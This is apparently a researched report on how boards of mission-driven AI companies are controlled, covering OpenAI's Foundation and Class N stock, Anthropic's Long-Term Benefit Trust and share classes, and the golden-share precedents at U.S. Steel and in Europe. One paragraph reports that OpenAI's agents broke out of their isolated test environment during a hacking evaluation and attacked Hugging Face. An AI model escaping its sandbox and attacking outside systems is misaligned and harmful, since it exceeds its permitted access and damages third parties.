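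The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision invalidating the stockholder agreement on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. Delay is a defence if an act is voidable, meaning that someone can have it set aside, but not if it is void from the start. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, the test for a void act is whether the company had any lawful way to grant the rights. A charter could have granted them, so the agreement was at most voidable. The court did not decide whether the agreement would have survived a timely challenge, and it avoided the substance of the new statute, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points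 out.

Section 122(18) makes contracts safer than they were in early 2024, but a charter right is still stronger because it lets the holder of a special class of stock elect that class's directors outright. A company can promise by contract to nominate the foundation's candidates, but stockholders who did not sign the contract can vote against them, and so can people who buy shares later.

Courts will not enforce a contract under section 122(18) against the company where it conflicts with the charter. If the company breaks its promise, the foundation has to ask a court to enforce it and may struggle to prove damages because it has lost no money, whereas an act that breaches the charter is void.

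A board can usually sign a contract without a stockholder vote. That makes contracts convenient for supporting promises, such as a right to information, but poorly suited to granting the right to elect directors.

### Golden shares in Europe

Governments have used golden shares for decades, mostly to keep some control over companies they were privatising. Britain has one in BAE Systems and France has one in Thales, both defence companies (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Many other European golden shares have come before the European Court of Justice, because a government's special powers can deter foreign investors and EU law protects the free movement of capital between member states.

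In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which let the government veto large purchases of the company's stock. The court accepted that protecting oil supplies was a legitimate aim but objected that investors could not tell when the government would refuse a purchase. On the same day, it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could object only to dealings in specific strategic assets and had to act within strict deadlines, and the companies could challenge their decisions in court. These shares also let the minister put two government representatives on each board, so the court tolerated some appointment rights.

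In 2007 the court ruled against a stronger appointment right. The city of Milan had reduced its stake in the utility AEM to about a third, but the company's rules still let the city choose a majority of the directors. The court found that this restricted the movement of capital because it gave the city control out of proportion to its investment. That year it also ruled against a German law that reserved seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board for the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony. Germany dropped those seats from the law, but Volkswagen's shareholders later restored two for Lower Saxony through the company's articles, as long as the state keeps at least 15 per cent of the ordinary shares.

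These cases are about governments, so they do not directly threaten a private foundation or trust. But the control the court objected to in Milan's case is much like what a mission body's special share is meant to provide. The LTBT's share lets it choose a majority of Anthropic's board but gives it no economic stake. How disproportionate this seems will depend on whether one thinks control should follow money or that the mission needs protection from investors.

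### The U.S. Steel share

Golden shares were rare in the United States until the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. President Joe Biden had blocked the purchase that January on national security grounds. President Donald Trump allowed it on condition that the companies sign a security agreement, under which U.S. Steel issued one share of Class G preferred stock to the government.

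The government's special share in U.S. Steel carries the right to appoint and remove one director. It pays no dividends, carries no other votes for directors, and cannot be transferred. The government's consent rights are separate powers in the charter. Without consent, U.S. Steel may not change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, delay promised investments or make a material acquisition of an American competitor. It may not let its average spot price over six months fall below 85 per cent of an industry index. The requirement for consent to close, idle or sell production sites expires in June 2027 for the Granite City plant in Illinois and in June 2035 for the others. The requirement for consent to cut base salaries expires in June 2030.

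The charter names Trump personally, so who exercises the rights depends on who is president. While Trump is in office, he or his designee gives or refuses consent, and under any other president the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, as PublicSource reported. Techdirt calls this the personal capture of a company's governance by a politician, and the charter's wording supports that criticism for Trump's own term.

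Trump appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as his director on 20 November 2025 in a *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025). Shapiro serves for as long as he remains a government employee, unless Trump decides otherwise. Friedman and colleagues describe the seat as one for an independent director, but this evidently does not require independence from the government.

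It is less clear whether anyone has used the vetoes. Fortune's Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used his authority to stop a planned shutdown at Granite City. U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that the president had vetoed a closure and said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace there because of customer demand, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. He claimed that nothing in the golden share prevented the company from doing what it wanted, but acknowledged it would need approval to close a plant.

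Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated in June 2026 that the government had not had to use the share, although it had affected the company's decisions "a little bit". He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" in CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. These accounts can all be roughly true, because if managers know that the government can forbid a closure, an informal conversation may be enough to prevent one without a formal veto on the record.

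By September 2026 the security agreement was also complicating contract talks with the United Steelworkers union at U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, as Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes.

### Choosing directors without directing them

At U.S. Steel, the government's right to appoint a director is much weaker than its vetoes. Nippon Steel can appoint up to eight directors, so the government's one director can see what the board is doing and argue with it but will be outvoted whenever the others agree. The government's power over plants and prices comes from the vetoes, which the parties had to write into the charter one by one.

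A mission body that elects most of a board has more power, but it still has to work through the directors, which can be too slow. If the LTBT's trustees objected to the release of a new Claude model, the company might release it before they could persuade or replace any directors.

Vetoes would fill part of this gap, but they can only block decisions. The golden share lets the U.S. government stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant, but not order it to build one. Vetoes also cover only decisions listed in advance, and those are easier to list for a steel company than for an AI developer, whose most dangerous decisions may be hard to predict. A longer list covers more decisions, but it moves authority from the board to the holder of the share. Under Delaware law, a holder that in practice runs the company can acquire a controlling stockholder's duties to the other investors.

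## Who has chosen OpenAI's directors since the 2025 restructuring?

When OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, received a special class of stock that lets it elect every director of OpenAI Group, along with vetoes over a short list of decisions. Formally, the Foundation has far more control over the Group than the American government has over U.S. Steel, where the government picks one director. But the Foundation's board still elects its own members, and in September 2026 nine of its eleven directors also sat on the Group's board.

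### How the two boards fill their seats

OpenAI's founding certificate made the Foundation a non-stock corporation, so nobody can buy shares in it and vote out its directors. The Foundation holds the Class N common stock of OpenAI Group (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N stock), and only the holder of that stock can elect the Group's directors. Under a 2025 memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board makes these appointments, so it chooses the directors of both the Foundation and the Group.

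The Foundation had eight directors in June 2026, and seven of them were also Group directors. In July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards. Under the rules, the eight Foundation directors had to elect them to the Foundation's board and then, acting for the Foundation as a stockholder, appoint them to the Group's board. No investor, employee or public official had a vote. Dina linked the choice to OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing, for which Wall Street experience is useful.

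Unlike appointment, removal also involves other stockholders. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove the Group's directors, but the California memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointing. Consistent with the memorandum, the campaign group Not For Private Gain found a charter rule that lets stockholders remove three directors a year from a board of nine by a two-thirds vote.

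Stockholders would struggle to do this against the Foundation's wishes. At the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the Group and Microsoft about 27 per cent. If every share counts equally in a removal vote, the other stockholders would need about nine-tenths of the votes the Foundation does not hold, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation's stake has shrunk since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the stake would have dropped to 22.3 per cent if all of that money bought new shares.

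The campaign worries that stockholders could use such a vote against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. A director who knows this might hold back, although the threat seems remote while Microsoft and the Foundation together own about half the company.

### What needs the Foundation's consent

The California memorandum quotes or paraphrases the parts of the Group's charter that require the Class N holder's prior written approval. Without it, the Group may not:

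- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission;
- sell material assets of the business as a whole, or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and other deals that give new owners control;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock;
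- change its charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

These clauses block most of the ways to defeat a special share. The last one expressly covers mergers, so a merger with a shell company could not cancel the Class N stock. The list omits enlarging the board, but that would not weaken a holder that elects every director. The exception for Class B is harder to explain, though the drafters may have counted Class B as stock with some vote on directors because its holders can take part in removing them.

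The list does not include hiring or dismissing the chief executive, setting the budget, lobbying, or signing government contracts. The Foundation can act on these matters only through the directors it appoints, unless a decision raises a safety question.

Outsiders cannot easily take the Class N stock from the Foundation, but the Foundation's board can decide to give it up. The Foundation would then lose its power to elect directors and its consent rights, because the memorandum guarantees them only while it holds the stock. Most of the directors who would make that decision also have duties to the company that the Foundation controls.

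### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she announced that she would not object to the revised plan. Bonta's office had reached an agreement with OpenAI a day earlier. The two attorneys general set nearly the same conditions.

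A majority of the Group's directors must be independent. Employees and managers don't count as independent, and neither do directors who, in the judgment of the Group's own board, have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group must have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, made up only of independent directors. The Foundation elects the Group's directors, but existing directors may well suggest the candidates through the nominating committee.

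Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not serve on the Group's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the Group helps train the directors who oversee it.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the Group to reduce risks and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a Group director, but he can attend the Group's board meetings and must receive the information its directors get. On safety and security matters, the committee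 and the Group's board may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the Group's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The state's attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Changes to the safety committee's authority also require advance notice, but OpenAI only has to report material amendments to the approval contract promptly. Delaware asked for advance notice of significant changes in governance.

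Notice does not give California's attorney general a veto, so if he disliked a proposal, he would have to persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a case against one of the world's most valuable companies, but it is much better than learning of a change after it has happened.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

The Foundation had nine directors at the restructuring, according to the technology site Neowin. One of them, Larry Summers, had left by June 2026. The two bankers joined in July, followed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). His appointment brought the board to eleven directors. The last column of the table lists the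 business ties that Not For Private Gain found for the other ten.

| Director | On the Foundation's board since | Also on the Group's board | Ties to OpenAI's business or market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | March 2024, after an earlier period | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers |
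| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Between March 2024 and October 2025 | No | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone, retired general | Between March 2024 and October 2025 | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Between March 2024 and October 2025 | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
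| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No | Joined after the list |

Altman is the only one of the Foundation's eleven directors who works for OpenAI, so in principle ten could vote against management. But nine of the eleven also sit on the Group's board, so only Kolter and Christiano would enter a dispute between the two boards without having already taken a side. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, replacing Group directors would take six Foundation votes, at least four of them from people who also sit on the Group's board.

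Unless a director changes sides, the Foundation can overrule the Group only on decisions that the Group's board approved by a single vote. If the Group's board approved a large contract by five votes to four, and the four dissenters thought it betrayed the mission, they and Kolter and Christiano would have six votes at the Foundation, enough to replace the directors who had outvoted them. If the Group had voted six to three, the dissenters' side would have only five votes at the Foundation and would lose. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation could not have overruled even a five-to-four decision, because its board would have tied five to five.

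It also would not help if the nine directors with conflicting roles stepped aside. If the quorum rule in the 2017 bylaws still applies, the remaining two of the eleven directors could not hold a valid meeting.

Christiano's arrival seems to meet Delaware's condition on overlap, but it may not meet California's. California requires that, within a year, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI described the same commitment as a second Foundation director leaving the Group's board to become a non-voting observer on it. Read strictly, California's condition calls for someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Bonta's office might well accept him anyway, since his appointment achieves the main purpose. But a strict reading could affect votes. If one of the nine left the Group's board and stayed on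 the Foundation's, the dissenters could win a Foundation vote after losing five to three at the Group.

### Why have the same people on both boards?

OpenAI says its two boards share directors so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. Directors who attend the Group's meetings know what the company is doing, whereas a separate board would depend on what the Group's managers chose to tell it. In November 2023 a conflict between the directors and the company's staff and investors nearly destroyed OpenAI, and two boards with different members could produce more such conflicts.

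Critics usually object that the directors oversee themselves and would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer wrote that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

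The problem is more serious for some decisions than for others because the directors' duties vary by subject. On safety and security, both boards must consider only the mission, so a director can apply the same standard on each. On other matters, a Group director has to balance the mission against the stockholders' interests, whereas a Foundation director owes loyalty to the mission. The same person might therefore be right to support a lobbying campaign as a Group director and to oppose it as a Foundation director. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart, and regret that the mission-only rule did not cover lobbying.

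The campaign also pointed out that if most of the Foundation's directors turn out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Class N stock would protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, and that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. This does not show that OpenAI was insincere about the mission, since a takeover by Musk could have threatened that too. But whether the stock serves the mission or the incumbents depends on who votes it.

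Business ties give some directors a further reason to go along with the company. Six of the eleven, a bare majority, have ties on the campaign's list, but some ties are stronger than others. Taylor's company depends on OpenAI's models, while BNY could presumably buy from a competitor if OpenAI slowed down, so Vince's judgment is less obviously at risk. The Foundation also has a financial interest in speed, because it will receive extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the safety committee towards releasing models.

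### Has the Foundation used its powers?

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 is the best evidence against Weissman's claim. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. It is unclear whether the delays came before or after the restructuring, or how long they lasted. Still, they show the committee using a direct veto without needing to replace anyone.

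OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is more troubling. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded stricter controls if it knew about the earlier warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

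The campaign found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The Foundation had also not appointed its own chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing his view of the committee, but the remark suggests he does not see overseeing safety as the Foundation's main job.

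Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the two states and rated five as compliant and eight as presumably compliant. It called three potentially non-compliant: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the Group's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Not For Private Gain did not claim a clear breach, which is notable because it had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan and could be expected to look for violations. But "presumably" often means only that it had seen no sign of a problem, because the contracts and the safety committee's full mandate are not public.

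### The two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive

If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it would have to act through the Group's directors. In an expert report, the law professor David Schizer described a bylaw that requires the votes of two-thirds of the non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary mentions this rule, so its exact terms are uncertain. If it applies to the Group's board as it stood in September 2026, with eight non-employee directors, six would have to vote to dismiss Altman, and any three could keep him in office.

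The rule would not have protected Altman in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted to dismiss him. It matters more on a larger board, where a few supporters can stop a majority from dismissing him.

The power to appoint directors can overcome such a rule, but slowly. If five of the eight wanted Altman to go and three refused, the five would be one vote short of the six they needed. With Kolter and Christiano, they would have seven votes at the Foundation, enough to replace one of the three with somebody who agreed with them. But they would first have to find a willing successor and remove a colleague for disagreeing, which would give staff and investors time to organise, as they did within days in 2023. The new director would also have to judge the dismissal independently.

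A rule like this would more seriously limit a mission body that elects only a bare majority of a board. If the body chose five of nine directors and dismissing the chief executive took six votes, its directors would need the vote of at least one director elected by someone else.

### What a stock-market listing could change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the regulator and had not decided on timing (Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In October it still planned to list the following year, according to AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*. A public version of the statement would have to explain what rights the Class N stock keeps after the listing. As of September 2026, the Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring,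 and Not For Private Gain was asking it to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contract would survive.

Selling shares to the public would not dilute the Class N stock's right to elect directors, but it would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the ordinary stock, making it somewhat easier for other stockholders to gather two-thirds of the votes and remove a director.

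The larger risk is that banks or investors ask for changes to the Class N rights as a condition of the listing. The Foundation's directors could refuse, but nine of them also sit on the board of the Group, which would have proposed the stock sale. If they agreed to reduce the rights materially, they would first have to give California 21 days' notice.

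## How do charters divide board seats between mission bodies, founders and investors?

The OpenAI Foundation elects every director of the company it controls. Under Anthropic's charter, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) fills a majority of the seats, and a general vote of the stockholders, in which seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes, fills the rest. Anthropic's investors also had their own seat until the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

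Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. Who is right depends largely on how many seats the trust can fill without anyone else's agreement.

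### From one seat in five to a majority

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the company's board had five seats, and the trust could fill one of them. Anthropic said the trust would gain seats as time passed and the company raised money, and would elect a majority within four years. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust would later fill three seats. Anthropic also created a seat for investors who joined in that year's funding round or later. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital held that seat.

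The founding directors thus kept control at first but agreed in advance to lose it. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which draws on a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware, one period ran from the date the board "determines" that Anthropic has raised $6 billion. This clause apparently set the timetable for the trust's seats. If so, the directors not chosen by the trust had some say over when its appointees would outnumber them, although they could hardly have denied for long that the company had raised the money.

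Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Its board had only four members that year, whom *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* lists as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi and Jay Kreps. The trust had chosen only Kreps. The charter's timetable may have delayed further appointments, or the trustees may not yet have chosen anyone else.

The board later grew from five seats to seven, and the trust's share from three to four. This may have solved a problem, because both Amodeis were already on the board, and three trust seats and one investor seat would have left room for only one of them on a board of five. With seven seats, the trust got its majority without either of them having to leave or depend on the trustees for election.

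### Four appointments and a resignation

The trust took almost two years to fill its four seats. Kreps, a co-founder of the data-software company Confluent, joined in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops inferred that the trust had elected him, since other electors had chosen the remaining directors. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

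| Date | Change | Directors elected by the trust | Other directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |

The trust's directors first formed a majority in April 2026 and lost it about a month later. loops presumed that Kreps had resigned because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

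The empty seat weakened the trust more than the even split suggests, because the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the three directors elected by the trust had opposed the other three, Dario Amodei could have decided the vote. Nothing indicates that the board ever split this way. But the trustees alone could have prevented such a tie by electing a fourth director, and they had not done so for more than four months.

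This kind of lapse is possible because the charter gives Class T directors a majority of the *authorised* seats, which include vacant ones. That protects the trust if somebody enlarges the board, but not if the trust leaves its own seats empty.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A, which the public can buy, carries both a claim on the company's profits and a regular vote.

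| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The LTBT | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One vote per share |
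| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |

The Class T and Class F powers apply to different votes, so adding them together as percentages of one total would misrepresent the structure, as Popular AI points out. The trust has no vote when stockholders decide on a merger, and the founders' 50.1 per cent does not count when the trust elects a Class T director.

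Anthropic also used the classes to raise money without giving away votes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it and some existing stockholders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reported that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought 313.25 million Class N shares at the same price, for about $26 billion. None of the seven got a vote on who runs Anthropic, although several sell it computing power or chips and compete with it. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) found that an agreement also limits Amazon's stake to 12 per cent.

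The employees' Class E stock has no role in ordinary elections. It matters mainly for changes to the trust because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders need the employees' votes to overrule the trust.

### How four people can direct 50.1 per cent of the votes

The Class F share carries exactly enough votes on each general matter to make up 50.1 per cent of the total, or about 1.004 votes (50.1 ÷ 49.9) for every Class A vote. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, that rises to about 12.05 billion. Even if every Class A holder voted against the founders' candidate for a seat, the candidate would win.

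Founder LLC decides how to cast those votes. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote in the LLC and a majority normally prevails, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the general vote by himself, unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. He and his sister have two of the seven votes and need two more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose own listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. How much this difference matters depends on whether the seven ever disagree. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so a member who wanted to oppose Amodei would have to win over three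 long-standing colleagues.

The co-founders also own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for them in total, including some stock options, with each holding between 241 million and 245 million. They can vote these shares individually, and Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo. But if four members of Founder LLC agree, the other three can still lose even if they vote their own shares with the public.

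If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders voted, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Deadlock is more likely after a co-founder leaves, because only continuing founders vote and six people can split evenly. The public's votes and the founders' own Class A shares would then decide the outcome.

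If more co-founders left and only three remained, two people could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, assuming a simple majority still decided. Once fewer than three have remained for 90 days, Anthropic must wait another 450 days before it can buy the share back for nothing. After that, Class A holders would elect the three general seats, and the trust would still elect its own directors, now with staggered terms.

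### Does the trust choose four directors or three?

Accounts of the listing disagree about the trust's fourth seat. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, a majority, and that the founders' vote decides the other three.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders were expected to control that committee, according to the article.

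Anthropic does not mention the consent rule on the cover of its registration statement. It says there that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, and the cover only summarises the charter, so the rule is plausible but unconfirmed. It is also too specific to dismiss as a journalist's simplification. If it exists, describing the trust as controlling a majority of the board is misleading.

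There were earlier hints of limits on the trust's choice of directors. loops noticed that the charter in force before the listing referred to a private "Voting Agreement" that the LTBT had apparently signed, and thought it might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. This does not establish that the agreement contained the consent rule, but it shows that the charter alone may not settle who can fill a seat.

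### Why a founder can sit on the nominating committee

Nasdaq's ordinary rules would keep Daniela Amodei off the nominating committee because they let only independent directors choose board candidates, and neither executives nor their close relatives count as independent.

In a "controlled company", one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. The rules do not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, or to leave executives' pay and the choice of nominees to independent directors. It still needs an independent audit committee. The reasoning is that if one holder can elect the board, independent nominators would achieve little by proposing people that holder does not want.

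Anthropic's exemption rests on the trust's majority, not the founders' votes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. So a manager was able to join the committee because of the powers of a trust that is supposed to be independent of management.

This probably makes little difference for six of the seven seats. The founders' votes decide who fills the three general seats whatever the committee recommends, and the trust does not need the committee's approval for the three directors it elects directly. But if the consent rule exists, Daniela Amodei helps decide whether the trust can have a fourth director. Judging the trust's independence would require knowing who else sits on the committee and how it votes. On a committee of three that decides by majority, for example, she would need one other member's vote to refuse a candidate.

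Anthropic has some counterweights. Hastings, whom the trust elected, is the lead independent director, according to a Reuters report that KSL.com carried. A lead independent director normally leads the independent directors when they meet without management, which is useful at a company where Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. But the lead independent director usually has only one vote and cannot overrule a committee.

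### A dispute, seat by seat

Suppose the trustees conclude that Anthropic is releasing dangerous models too quickly. They want a board that will replace the chief executive, but the co-founders and all seven directors support him. The trust does not have to give the founders reasons, and the founders can't vote on the trust's seats.

| Account of the rules | Seats the trust can change alone | Seats Founder LLC can change alone | Seats that need the trust and the committee |
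| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stokel-Walker | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| HeadTopics | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under the rules Stokel-Walker describes, the trust replaces its four directors with people who share its concerns. The new directors must still exercise their own judgment, but if they all agree, they can dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three. The founders can replace their three directors, but this does not change the result.

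Under the rules that HeadTopics describes, the trust can replace only three. The vote then depends on the seventh director:

- If the seventh director supports the chief executive, the motion to dismiss him fails by four votes to three. The trust cannot replace the seventh director unless the committee agrees.
- If the seventh director comes to share the trust's concerns, the motion passes by four votes to three. The founders cannot undo this by removing the director, because their votes do not fill that seat and the committee's power is only to give or refuse consent.
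- If the seat is empty, the vote is three against three, and a tied motion fails. The committee can keep it empty by refusing every candidate.

The consent rule therefore protects whoever already holds the seat from both sides. But a vacancy favours the founders, because the chief executive stays in office by default and the trust needs four votes to change that. If the charter that Anthropic adopted for the listing kept the tie-breaking rule of early October, a vacancy would also let the chief executive pass ordinary proposals over the opposition of the trust's three directors.

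A Delaware board normally appoints its own committees, so four directors who agree with the trust could replace the members of the nominating committee and then approve a like-minded successor to the seventh director. The trust's other three directors could not do this without the seventh director's vote. Because both the dismissal and control of the committee could depend on that vote, the seventh director is the most important appointment on the board.

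The rule can reasonably be defended as a safeguard against the trustees, a few people with no money at stake who could otherwise replace a majority of the board of a very valuable company whenever they liked. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. A director whom both sides accept reduces that gamble. But the trust exists for occasions when the founders disagree with the trustees, and a founder may then have a say in whether the trust gets its fourth vote.

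If the trust won the vote, the co-founders could threaten to resign, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But if five of the seven left, too few would remain to keep the Class F share, and the founders would lose their 50.1 per cent once the 90 days and the 450 days had passed. In the meantime, Anthropic might still lose the people it most needs, and the trustees would have to weigh that before acting.

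The division of seats works better as a defence against outsiders. A merger at Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so a buyer would have to persuade directors whom the trust can replace and at least four members of Founder LLC. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compared Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors felt obliged to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022. He said in the story that HeadTopics retold that directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than the price.

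Board seats matter only for decisions that reach the board. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Even if the trust won a majority, management might therefore still release such a model without a board vote. Before the listing, the charter did require Anthropic to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors but no power to veto the action.

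### What investors get instead

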